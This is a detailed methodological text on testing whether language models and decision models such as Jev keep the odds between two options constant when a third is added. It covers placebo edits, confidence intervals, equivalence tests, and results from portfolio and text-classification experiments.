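The instruction can have a large effect. Mohammadi measured the influence of each word in the flight questions by replacing them all with underscores, restoring them one at a time in 1,000 random orders, and averaging how far each word moved the log odds. In the main example, the most influential item for Muse Glimmer was the "B" at the end of "Answer with a single letter, A or B." The two prices and two travel times together accounted for 11% of the total influence. Across all sixteen flight questions, the instruction typically accounted for 40%.

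These percentages depend partly on how the model responds to prompts full of underscores, which nobody would normally write. Removing a price or travel time while leaving the rest of the prompt intact had several times the effect that its average influence suggests. Even so, changing the instruction along with the menu is an unnecessary risk.

An instruction such as "Reply with one letter only" works for both menus, and "Here are the options" can replace the sentence that gives the number of options. Experimenters who require answers in a fixed data format should also check whether the format lists the permitted labels, because that list will change when C is added and may reach the model as part of the prompt.

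### Placebo edits

Even with the same instruction, the larger menu contains an extra line of text. A placebo edit measures how much the odds change when the extra line is not an option. The experimenter keeps only A and B on the menu and adds a neutral sentence, about as long as option C, where C would go. In the flight example, this sentence could be "This question is one of several in the survey."

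Suppose the log odds of A against B are 0.20 nats with only A and B, 0.45 with the neutral placebo sentence, and 0.60 with C. Adding C shifts the log odds by 0.40 nats, but the placebo alone shifts them by 0.25, so only the remaining 0.15 nats is evidence that the model responded to C as an option. The full 0.40 nats still counts as a violation of IIA, because IIA requires the log odds to be the same with and without C, whatever causes the difference.

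A sentence that looks neutral can have a large effect. Mohammadi found that putting "You are a consumer" in a separate message before the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, a shift of 2.1 nats. The effect of extra text also doesn't always grow with its length, since four invisible characters had a larger effect on Muse Glimmer than five did.

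A single placebo sentence is therefore a poor baseline. A better method is to write a different one for each wording and subtract the shift it causes from the shift caused by C in the same wording. The standard error of the average difference then includes the variation between placebo sentences. If individual placebo shifts are often as large as the shifts caused by C, a result from one wording is weak evidence about the effect of C itself.

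The placebo matches the length of the larger menu but has no third label or third option to choose. The equal-sized menus described earlier control for these differences. Using both designs helps separate the effects of extra text, a third option and C's particular qualities.

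## Testing whether the odds between two options change

The odds shift is the change in the log odds of A against B when C is added, and IIA requires it to be zero. The shift estimated from sampled answers is almost never exactly zero, even for a perfect Luce chooser, so the experimenter has to know how large a shift chance alone could produce.

### The odds shift and its standard error

Let a₁ and b₁ be the numbers of answers that chose A and B from the smaller menu, and a₂ and b₂ the numbers from the larger one. Then

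odds shift = ln(a₂/b₂) − ln(a₁/b₁)

standard error = √(1/a₁ + 1/b₁ + 1/a₂ + 1/b₂)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, credits this interval to a 1955 paper by Woolf. Neither formula uses the answers in which the model chose C, so more of the sample goes unused when the model chooses C often.

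Suppose the experimenter collects 100 answers per menu, and the model rarely chooses C and splits its answers evenly between A and B. A and B then each get about 50 answers in each menu, so the standard error of the shift in log odds is √(4/50), or 0.28 nats. The shift is statistically significant at the 5% level only if a 50–50 split in the smaller menu becomes at least about 64–36 in the larger one.

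The smallest count affects the standard error most. The percentages in the earlier family question from *Measuring the Machine* imply a shift of 0.88 nats. If they were counts from 100 answers per menu, the standard error would be 0.48 nats, so the shift would not be significant. The smallest count, 7, would contribute about 60% of the variance.

Mirrored layouts cancel position bias, but the bias still makes the estimate less precise. If the model has no position bias, splitting each menu's 100 answers between the two layouts leaves the standard error at 0.28 nats. If the first slot has a bonus of 2 nats, the model picks whichever of two evenly matched options comes first 88% of the time. The standard error then rises to 0.44 nats, and the experimenter needs about 2.4 times as many answers to bring it back to 0.28.

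Economists often can't vary the menu, so they test IIA by fitting a logit model to people's choices, then removing one option from the data and checking whether the fitted model changes. *Testing for IIA in the Multinomial Logit Model* (Cheng and Long, 2007) uses simulations to evaluate the three most common tests. Tests that remove options from the data can be unreliable in small samples. The data also don't show what people who chose the removed option would have chosen without it, whereas an experimenter can offer a language model the smaller menu.

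### How many answers a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift, the experimenter needs a standard error no larger than the true shift divided by 2.8. If p is A's share of the answers that chose A or B, the number of answers needed per menu is roughly

n = 2 × 2.8² / (p × (1 − p) × shift²)

| True shift (nats) | Answers per menu, 50–50 pair | Answers per menu, 90–10 pair |
|---|---|---|
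| 0.1 | 6,300 | 17,400 |
| 0.2 | 1,570 | 4,360 |
| 0.3 | 700 | 1,940 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 700 |
| 1.0 | 60 | 170 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Detecting the 0.10-nat shift that Rajput and colleagues found for a similar label would take more than 6,000 sampled answers per menu in a single question. They could detect it because they averaged over hundreds of questions and their decision model returned probabilities instead of single choices.

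These numbers are for one wording, and a claim about wordings in general also needs enough wordings.

### Zero counts

If the model never chooses B from one of the menus, the experimenter has to adjust the counts to get a finite estimate, usually by adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. Suppose the model chooses A 95 times and B 5 times from the smaller menu, and A all 100 times from the larger one. With 0.5 added, the shift is 2.4 nats and the standard error is 1.5, so the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 5.4 nats.

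Agresti recommends extending the interval to infinity on the side that the zero count leaves unbounded. Here the upper limit would be infinite, because 100 answers for A and none for B are compatible with arbitrarily large odds in A's favour.

Agresti also recommends replacing the uniform 0.5 with amounts that pull the counts towards independence. In this table, independence means that the odds of A against B are the same in both menus, which is what IIA requires. The method adds 0.975 to each of A's counts and 0.025 to each of B's. The estimated shift becomes 5.4 nats, with a standard error of 6.3. The data are inconclusive under both rules, but the estimates differ by about 3 nats, so the size of the estimate depends mostly on the choice of rule.

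In Agresti's simulations with ten observations per group, intervals based on adding 0.5 worked well for true shifts up to about 2.4 nats and became seriously unreliable beyond about 4. With the other method, serious problems began only at about 7.5 nats.

The effect of adding 0.5 depends on the sample size, so it can create an apparent shift when the two menus have different numbers of answers. If A wins all 20 answers to the smaller menu and all 50 answers to the larger one, the odds appear to shift by 0.9 nats. The experimenter should therefore collect equal numbers of answers, choose the rule in advance, and repeat the analysis with a different constant. Rajput and colleagues, for example, added 0.005 to each probability and found that adding 0.01 instead changed none of their verdicts.

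### Testing many pairs

A study that tests 40 focal pairs at the 5% level will find two significant shifts on average even if the model satisfies IIA. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 87%.

To apply Holm's correction to 40 tests, the experimenter sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Rajput and colleagues used this method for their ten main comparisons, which covered five kinds of added option in two datasets.

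The correction makes each shift harder to detect. The experimenter would need about 1,470 answers per menu, instead of 700, to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 nats in a given pair at the strictest of these thresholds. If the question is whether the model violates IIA in general, using the average shift over all the pairs as the main test is more efficient.

Testing several added options against the same smaller menu causes a different problem. Every shift is measured from the same smaller-menu sample, so if A happens to do badly in that sample, every added option will appear to help A. Five shifts in the same direction may then look like five separate findings when they all come from one unlucky sample. Collecting more answers for the smaller menu reduces this risk. With five added options, it is most efficient to collect about 2.2 (√5) times as many answers for the smaller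 menu as for each larger one.

### Why averaging absolute shifts misleads

Positive and negative shifts can cancel, so it is tempting to drop the signs and average the absolute values. But sampling noise also makes absolute values positive. In the example with 100 answers per menu, a model with no true shift would show a mean absolute shift of

0.28 × √(2/π) = 0.23 nats

Averaging over more pairs doesn't reduce the false shift, because every pair has the same bias. Collecting 400 answers per menu instead of 100 would halve it to 0.11 nats. If one model had 100 answers per menu and another had 400, the first would look twice as inconsistent even if both satisfied IIA exactly.

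Subtracting the noise doesn't solve the problem either. If every pair had a true shift of 0.3 nats, the mean absolute shift with 100 answers would be 0.34. Subtracting 0.23, the mean from noise alone, would leave 0.11, about a third of the correct figure. The noise adds less when there is a real shift, because fewer of the estimates fall on the wrong side of zero. Rajput and colleagues avoid this by using squared shifts, from which they can subtract an estimate of the noise without bias.

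### Claiming that IIA holds

A non-significant shift in the odds doesn't show that IIA holds. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal and found the phrase "no effect" in 108 articles, almost all of which had inferred it from a non-significant result. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) addresses claims that compression barely changes a model's performance, and points out that no change is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

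In an equivalence test, the experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest shift that would matter, and then tests whether the data rule out shifts at least that large in either direction. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

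Lakens notes that combining this with the ordinary significance test gives four possible results. Here they are for a margin of 0.10 nats:

| Estimated shift | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.07 | No violation detected, and any shift is smaller than the margin |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.09 | IIA fails, but by less than the margin |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.24 to 0.56 | IIA fails, and the shift is larger than the margin |
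| 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.31 to 0.61 | Undetermined |

An experiment with 100 answers per menu might produce the result in the last row. Reporting that result as evidence for IIA would be wrong, since the interval includes shifts of half a nat.

An equivalence test needs slightly more answers than a significance test. If the true shift is zero and the pair is evenly split, the number needed per menu for 80% power is

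n = 8 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / margin²

This gives about 760 answers for a margin of 0.3 nats and 6,850 for a margin of 0.1.

When there is no practical basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. That makes sense when participants are scarce, but it lets an experimenter justify a wide margin by collecting few answers. More answers are usually easy to collect from a language model, so the margin should be based on the intended use. If A and B are chosen equally often, a change of 0.1 nats in the log odds changes A's share by 2.5 percentage points, which might be negligible for one shopper but important for a seller with millions of customers.

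Rajput and colleagues set a margin of 0.10 nats in advance for one of their tests. In a different comparison, adding a label similar to the correct answer produced an average shift of almost zero, which they called "a null not rejected, not an equivalence".

Passing an equivalence test on the average shift shows only that the average is small, since large shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. Claiming that IIA holds approximately for each pair also requires evidence that the individual shifts are small.

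### The portfolio experiment

Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models in June 2026. They drew portfolios from a grid of 170 combinations of expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%). For the IIA test, the model chose between two portfolios and then, in a separate session, among the same two and a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. They used mirrored layouts to correct for position bias. They set the temperature to 1 and ended the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token was the choice.

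For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits, using 930 prompts for the IIA test. For the five proprietary models, they mostly had to sample answers. They included only models that could answer without reasoning first, so the sample includes some fairly old ones, such as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

They convert each odds shift D into a score:

score = 2 / (1 + exp|D|)

A score of 1 means that the odds didn't move, and the score approaches 0 as the shift grows. These are the averages over the menus:

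| Model | Measured from | IIA score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Logits | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Logits | 0.824 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Token probabilities | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Logits | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Logits | 0.644 |
| GPT-4o mini | Sampled answers | 0.586 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Sampled answers | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Sampled answers | 0.498 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Logits | 0.327 |
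| Qwen 3 14B | Logits | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o | Sampled answers | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Logits | 0.122 |

Across the twelve models, the correlation between these scores and the scores for position bias is only about 0.24. This is weaker than Buchanan and Foster describe. They say that the two vary closely, and suggest that the same sensitivity to position causes both problems. Gemma 2 9B has one of the best scores for position bias and one of the worst for IIA, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has almost the opposite pattern.

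### The sampled scores

The scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the two Claude models are less reliable than the rest. Buchanan and Foster asked these models each three-option question 50 times, using at most 400 base menus. Their schedule doesn't list a separate number of repetitions for the two-option questions in this comparison, but it lists 20 or 25 for their other two-option questions.

The score depends on the absolute shift, so noise always lowers the expected score of a model that satisfies IIA. With 50 answers to each menu, such a model would average about 0.84 instead of 1 for an evenly split pair, and about 0.66 for a pair split 98–2, with 0.5 added to each count. In the 98–2 case, a single answer can lower the score to 0.49, because if A wins 50–0 in one menu and 49–1 in the other, the apparent shift is 1.1 nats.

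Buchanan and Foster don't explain how they handled zero counts, which must have been common. GPT-4o's position bias was so strong that, with two identical portfolios, it would choose the same label in all 50 answers about 78% of the time. If they added 0.5 to each count and used 20 answers for the smaller menu, a pair would score 0.58 when GPT-4o chose the same portfolio every time in both menus, because of the sample-size problem described earlier.

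Zero counts can also hide a violation. Suppose adding the third portfolio lowers the log odds of A against B from 8 to 6 nats. The correct score is 0.24, but with 50 answers to each menu, the model would probably never choose B, and the measured score would be 1.

The four sampled scores could therefore be too low or too high, so ranking these models against those measured from logits is unsafe. The evidence that a worse portfolio shifts the odds is much stronger for the other eight models, whose scores don't depend on counting answers.

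### Temperature and scale in the index

A lower temperature worsens the score. If D is 1 nat at a temperature of 1, the score is 0.54, but at a temperature of 0.5 it is 0.24. Buchanan and Foster used the same temperature for every model, so temperature differences don't distort comparisons within their study, but they could distort comparisons with other studies.

However, using the same temperature for every model doesn't make their logits comparable. A small difference between portfolios produces a large difference in logits in some models and almost none in others. A model that picked at random would get a perfect score.

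Buchanan and Foster measure this responsiveness separately. They assume that each portfolio's value is its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and fit a scale that converts differences in value into nats. The scale is 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the risk penalty held fixed, one extra percentage point of return therefore multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by about 4.4 for Gemma and 1.04 for Llama.

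Inverting the score formula gives the shift that corresponds to each model's average score. Dividing that shift by the scale expresses it in percentage points of expected return:

| Model | Implied shift (nats) | Fitted scale | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
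| Gemma 2 9B | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |

The table lists the models from best to worst IIA score, and the scale increases down almost the whole table, with only Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B out of order. Ranking the models by IIA score is therefore nearly the same as ranking them by how weakly they respond to the portfolios. When the violations are measured in points of return instead, Gemma 4 moves from last place to first, and Llama 3.1 8B falls from first to second last.

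These conversions are approximate. The score formula is curved, so the shift implied by an average score is somewhat smaller than the average absolute shift. Buchanan and Foster also fitted the scales on different menus from those in the IIA test, and the scale varies with the menus used. But the reversal between Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B also appears with their two alternative prompts. Across the three prompts, Gemma 4's shift converts to between 1.3 and 1.8 points, and Llama's to between 4 and 11.

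Nats are better for measuring how far a third option can move the model's choices in close calls. In an evenly split pair, a shift of 2.73 nats would raise one option's share from 50% to 94%, while 0.16 nats would raise it to only 54%. Points of return are better for comparing how much the third option matters relative to the things the model is supposed to consider. Using points of return also cancels out temperature, which affects the shift and the fitted scale equally.

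### When scale changes with the menu

Some software scales the logits differently depending on the number of options. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested Laya, a small open model that returns a probability for each option. Before calculating the probabilities, Laya's software divides the logits by a temperature, which has separate settings for two options, three to five, six to ten, and eleven or more.

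Suppose the temperature is 1 for two options and 0.8 for three, and the logits of A and B differ by 2 in both menus. The log odds between A and B are then 2 nats with two options and 2.5 with three. The probabilities violate IIA, but the whole shift comes from the software's temperature setting. Khan and colleagues therefore compared the raw logits. The gap between the correct option and a fixed rival still grew by 0.24 to 2.07 nats each time the number of options doubled, so Laya violates IIA even without the change in temperature.

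A pure change of scale has no effect on an evenly split pair, because the pair's log odds are zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero. A test that used only near-ties would therefore miss a change of scale, although near-ties are the best pairs for detecting most shifts. Adding some pairs with odds of around 4 to 1 would reveal it, if the experimenter calculates the log odds of the favourite against the other option so that shifts in different pairs don't cancel.

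### Training a model to keep its odds

Buchanan and Foster also used extra training to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude to risk. When they trained only for risk attitude, a nearly risk-neutral version had an IIA score of 0.355. They then added penalties for changing the odds when a worse portfolio was added to the menu, along with other penalties and more training menus. The score rose to 0.948 on menus the model hadn't seen. The scale also rose, from 0.73 to 1.00, so a lower scale can't explain the improvement. In points of return, the shift fell from about 2.1 to 0.1.

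They also trained the nearly risk-neutral version to three different scales. At scales of 1, 2 and 4, the IIA scores were 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496. The scores fell partly because multiplying every logit by a constant also multiplies the shifts, but that alone would have given scores of about 0.90 and 0.80 at scales 2 and 4. Measured in points of return, the shift grew from 0.10 to 0.28, so the model trained to the highest scale also became more sensitive to the third portfolio.

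### Stable order, unstable strength

Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ordering of the portfolios is relatively stable but how strongly it prefers one to another is not, and that this instability is visible only when the model is close to indifferent. Their evidence for stable ordering is good for two-option menus. The models always favoured a portfolio that was better on both counts, and their preferences among three portfolios offered two at a time were mostly consistent, with scores from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to a perfect 1.

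Their results on position bias show why near-indifference matters. When they swapped the positions of the two portfolios, the open-weight models still chose the same position in none of the 1,260 cases where one portfolio had a higher return and less risk. The rate was 14% when one portfolio had a higher return but more risk, and 42% when the two had equal estimated value.

An added option should work similarly, since it can change the favourite only if its effect outweighs the original preference. None of Buchanan and Foster's six measures counts how often adding the third portfolio changed which of the original two the model favoured, but the shifts in points of return give a rough idea of when it could. Gemma 4's shift is worth 1.8 points, so it can reverse the model's preference only if the two portfolios differ in value by less than that. For Llama 3.1 8B, the limit is about 4.1 points.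 A worse third portfolio could therefore reverse Llama's preference over a wider range of pairs than Gemma's, even though Llama has the best IIA score of the twelve models.

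## A preregistered odds test of a hosted decision model, step by step

Sampling noise and zero counts make some of Buchanan and Foster's scores hard to interpret. Rajput and colleagues had less trouble with both, because they tested a model that returns probabilities and measured its noise directly. They fixed their hypotheses, texts, added options and analysis code, then made 299,463 calls to one version of Jev for about $7.

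The company TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. A user sends a text, a question and up to 255 options, and Jev returns a probability for each option without writing anything. In *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first nine days of research on Jev, Tang and Zheng (2026) note that TypeSafe has not published the architecture or the training data. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and can return different probabilities for identical calls, both of which complicate a test of IIA. In one experiment by Rajput and colleagues, for about 40% of the texts, three identical calls did not all return the same probabilities.

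### The texts and the menus

The texts came from three classification datasets. BANKING77 contains bank customers' queries on 77 topics, CLINC150 contains requests of 150 kinds, and AG News contains news items on four topics. Rajput and colleagues used 1,000 texts from each of the first two and 500 from the third, which served as a control.

As before, A is the correct label and B is its strongest wrong rival. Suppose a customer writes "My new card still hasn't come". A might be "card arrival" and B "card delivery estimate". The smaller menu would contain only those two. Each larger menu would add one of the five kinds of label described earlier, such as a news topic or a paraphrase of B like "expected card delivery date".

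The test used six calls to run the smaller menu three times in each order. It used eight calls for each larger menu, running it once in each of the six orders and a second time in the two orders with C last. There were five larger menus, one for each added option, so each text took 46 calls, and all the texts together took 115,000. Most of the other calls tested longer menus, extra questions in the same request, and yes/no questions about single labels.

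Rajput and colleagues shuffled all the calls together, so a six-hour pause when their account ran out of credit could not be mistaken for an effect of the menu. They reran the smaller menus at the end, and the average log odds had moved by only 0.001 nats.

The shift analyses use only the 647 texts that Rajput and colleagues call contested, meaning that both labels had substantial support. Of these, 319 came from BANKING77, 254 from CLINC150 and 74 from AG News.

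### Removing noise from a squared shift

Noise inflates squared shifts as well as absolute ones, but for squared shifts the correction is simple. Let one run of a menu mean one call with A before B and one with B before A, with the two log odds averaged. Let d be the true shift for a text, and let e₂ and e₃ be the noise in one run of the smaller and larger menus. The measured shift is

D = d + e₃ − e₂

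If the two noise terms are independent and average zero, then

average of D² = d² + variance of e₃ + variance of e₂

A second run of each menu gives an estimate of the two variances. Let n₃ be the difference between the two runs of the larger menu. The true log odds cancel, leaving the difference between two independent noise terms, so n₃² averages twice the variance of e₃. In the same way, n₂² averages twice the variance of e₂. Half the sum of n₃² and n₂² therefore averages exactly the amount by which D² is too large, and the corrected value

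y = D² − (n₃² + n₂²)/2

averages d². The two menus can have different amounts of noise, because each supplies its own correction. The halving applies when D comes from one run of each menu. If D came from the average of both runs, its noise variance would be half as large and the experimenter would subtract a quarter of the sum.

Suppose the log odds for one text are 0.80 and 0.95 in two runs of the smaller menu, and 1.20 and 1.00 in two runs of the larger one. The first runs give D = 0.40, so D² is 0.160. The repeat differences are 0.15 and 0.20, and half the sum of their squares is 0.031. Subtracting this from D² gives a corrected value of 0.129, and its square root is a shift of 0.36 nats.

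One text is not enough for a reliable estimate. If D had been 0.05 in the example, y would have been −0.029, which has no real square root. The experimenter should average y over all the texts, including negative values, before taking the square root. Replacing the negative values with zero would bring back the upward bias.

The result is a root-mean-square (RMS) shift, which gives extra weight to large shifts. An RMS shift of 0.20 nats could mean that every text shifted by 0.20 nats, or that 4% of texts shifted by 1 nat and the rest didn't shift.

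The correction also can't remove errors that are the same in both runs, which rounding can cause. With the 0.005 that Rajput and colleagues added to each probability, one step of 0.01 changes the log odds by 0.04 nats near an even split but by 0.18 when B goes from 0.05 to 0.06. They repeated the analysis using only texts where B had a probability of at least 0.10 in the smaller menu. The shifts did not shrink, so rounding is unlikely to explain them.

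### What one added option did

These are the results for each kind of added option. The average shifts and the last two columns are for C in last place.

| Added option | RMS shift: banking, CLINC150, news (nats) | Average shift towards A (nats) | Top choice changed, banking | C's share, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label | 0.20, 0.23, 0.17 | 0.05 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Random label | 0.20, 0.21, 0.24 | 0.03 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
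| Similar to A | 0.31, 0.26, 0.24 | 0.01 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Similar to B | 0.32, 0.24, 0.25 | 0.10 | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52, 0.43, 0.56 | 0.36 | 14.7% | 10.4% |

In the two main datasets, run-to-run noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats, and all ten shifts were statistically significant after Holm correction. Jev therefore violates IIA, even when the added option is unrelated to the text.

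The unrelated label mostly shifted different texts in different directions. Its average shift towards A accounts for only about 5% of its mean squared shift, compared with more than half for the paraphrase. This small average shift appeared only where Jev already favoured A, which would fit a slight change of scale like the one in Laya's software.

A label similar to B took probability mainly from B, as in the similarity effect in people. Rajput and colleagues count this as evidence against an attraction effect, which would have helped B. But a proper test of attraction needs a decoy that is clearly worse than its target, which these labels can't provide. The similarity explanation fits A less well than B. A label similar to A hardly moved the average odds when it was listed last, but moved them towards A by 0.10 nats when it was listed first.

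Top-choice flips were much less common than shifts, but more common than noise would explain. Repeating an identical call changed the top choice for only about 1% of banking texts, while adding the paraphrase changed it for 31% of contested banking texts. Some of those flips were probably from B to its paraphrase, which means the same thing. Overall accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% with two options, so the flips corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

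The effect seems to come from the list of options itself. Adding as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same request changed A's average probability by less than 0.001. Replacing the labels with numbered ones such as "Option 37", and moving the original wording into a description, left the shifts as large as before.

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, found a related effect when Qwen3-8B chose among 20 options. They kept the model's three leading candidates in place, with the same letters, and rearranged only the others, which usually had almost no probability. This changed 15.3% of the answers, slightly more than the 14.0% that changed when they rearranged only the three candidates. The result is further evidence that options with almost no chance of being chosen can affect the choice, although reordering a menu is not a test of IIA.

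### Near-copies and elimination by aspects

The paraphrase tests an old objection to Luce's model. In 1960, the economist Gerard Debreu imagined someone choosing between a recording of a Debussy suite and one of a Beethoven symphony. Suppose the person is equally likely to pick either, and the shop then adds a second, equally good recording of the same symphony. Luce's model now gives each recording a probability of 1/3, so adding a near-copy of the Beethoven recording lowers Debussy's probability from 1/2 to 1/3. It would be more natural for Debussy to stay at 1/2 and for the two Beethoven recordings to get 1/4 each.

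*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) illustrates the same problem, which economists call the duplicates problem, with a train and two buses of different colours. The problem is especially common with language. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses the options "dog", "cat" and "feline", and argues that people's preferences among texts can't satisfy IIA because any text has others that are virtually equivalent.

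In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a model that handles near-copies better. Each option is a set of features, called aspects, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. This repeats until one option is left.

*Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) applies elimination by aspects to Debreu's records. Suppose "Beethoven" and "Debussy" have equal weights and almost nothing distinguishes the two Beethoven recordings. Half the time, the chooser picks "Debussy" first and takes the Debussy recording. Otherwise it picks "Beethoven", eliminates the Debussy and splits evenly between the two Beethovens. Adding the second Beethoven recording therefore raises the odds of the Debussy against the first Beethoven from 1 to 2, a shift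 of ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

A near-copy can change the favourite. If people choose the Beethoven over the Debussy by 52% to 48%, adding the second Beethoven splits the 52% into 26% for each Beethoven, and the Debussy becomes the most popular choice with 48%. This breaks the fish-and-steak rule, but it doesn't violate regularity, because elimination by aspects is a random utility model.

Rajput and colleagues compared both models with Jev's answers on 547 contested texts from the two main datasets, excluding cases where the paraphrase was closer in meaning to A than to B. A's starting probability averaged 0.656.

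| | Luce model | Elimination by aspects | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of A against B (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.365 |
| Shift of A against B and its paraphrase combined (nats) | −0.69 | 0 | −0.11 |
| A's probability afterwards | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrase's part of the combined share | 1/2 | 1/2 | about 1/3 |

Jev's result matches neither set of predictions, and Rajput and colleagues class it as intermediate. In probability terms, it is much closer to the elimination-by-aspects prediction, because A's probability fell by less than two percentage points.

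Most of the gap between 0.365 and 0.69 comes from how Jev divided probability between the two wordings. If A keeps its share and a near-copy takes a fraction f of B's share, the log odds of A against B rise by −ln(1 − f). That is 0.69 nats (ln 2) when f is 1/2 and 0.41 when f is 1/3. The prediction of ln 2 therefore depends on the chooser being indifferent between the original and the copy.

Elimination by aspects doesn't require that indifference. In Kohli and Jedidi's formula, two similar options divide their combined share in proportion to the weights of the aspects that distinguish them. If the original wording's distinguishing aspects had about twice the weight of the paraphrase's, and both weights were small, elimination by aspects could produce averages close to Jev's. The experiment rules out the Luce model for Jev, but it rules out elimination by aspects only if the copies are equally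 attractive.

### Longer menus

Rajput and colleagues also lengthened the menu step by step, keeping A and B in the first two places. One series added unrelated labels. The other added labels from the same dataset, then unrelated ones when those ran out. They measured the shifts on 283 contested texts and accuracy on all 1,000 texts in this experiment.

| Options in the menu | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
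|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift, unrelated labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| RMS shift, same-dataset labels (nats) | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, same-dataset labels | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

The shift grew with every doubling of the menu, but accuracy barely changed up to 64 options. The shift does more harm to programs that use the probabilities themselves. If A and B are the only two options and A has a probability of 0.70, a shift of 1 nat in their odds changes A's probability to 0.46 or 0.86, depending on the direction. A bank that sends queries to a human whenever the top probability is below 0.60 would need to choose a new threshold each time it changed its list of topics.

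Adding unrelated labels increasingly shifted the odds towards the wrong answer, by an average of 0.31 nats at 255 options. Khan and colleagues found the opposite in Laya, where longer menus helped the correct option against a fixed rival. They used a randomly chosen rival instead of the strongest one, which may account for some of the difference. Their largest result came from a version of Laya that divides its logits by 5, so a growth of 2.07 nats per doubling in the raw logits is only 0.41 nats in the probabilities that users see.

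Jev may treat a list of 255 options differently from a list of three. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe describes a procedure for long lists that scores the options independently and then makes an explicit choice. The shift could therefore grow partly because the procedure changes.

### Scoring options separately

Kev-4B scores each option independently of the others and comes close to satisfying IIA, but it also has the problem that Debreu described. Adding a paraphrase of B lowered the log odds of A against the two wordings combined by 0.56 nats, close to the Luce prediction of 0.69. Each extra option also takes a share of the probability. On contested texts, adding unrelated labels to go from two options to 255 reduced Kev's accuracy from 74.7% to 57.8% and Jev's from 72.9% to 62.7%.

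The prompt-based Qwen model, which had the largest shifts, is a weak point of comparison because its accuracy on the contested texts was only 54.9% with two options, hardly better than guessing. Its large shifts may reflect the model not knowing the answer more than they reflect prompting in general.

Jev can also score options separately. Rajput and colleagues asked it one yes/no question per label, all in the same request, and took the label with the highest probability of "yes". Adding labels changed the ratio between A's and B's scores by less than 0.02 nats. However, accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower than when Jev chose from the list, and with 128 options it was 69.3% instead of 84.9%. Tied scores explain little of this, since counting every tie as correct would still leave a gap of about 7 points.

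One likely reason is that a yes/no question doesn't ask which label fits best. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave Jev texts with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Its three probabilities of "yes" added up to 1.14 on average, and the probability for a given label differed by about 0.09 between yes/no and list questions. TypeSafe itself describes list answers as relative to the options and yes/no answers as absolute.

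Reading the options separately need not reduce accuracy. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, trained small models that differed only in whether they read the options together or separately. Separate reading did better by 5.8 points of chance-corrected skill after the same number of training steps, and by 2.8 points with roughly equal computing power. The advantage appeared only in models that started from a reranker, which was already trained to score one query and one candidate at a time. Separate reading required 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model.

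Huang, Teng and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their method scores each option alone, keeps at least the three best, and compares those in several orders. On two open-weight models, it averaged 69.0% accuracy, against 63.3% for separate scoring alone. On Jev, it scored 81.5%, against 80.6% for Jev's ordinary answers.

They designed the method to remove the effect of option order and did not test IIA. The method should help with long menus, because most unrelated labels would never reach the final comparison. It would not help with Rajput and colleagues' three-option menus, because it would keep all three options.

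### How far the results extend

The study covers only version 1.13.0 of Jev. Version 1.14 already exists, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). The shift estimates cover only the contested texts.

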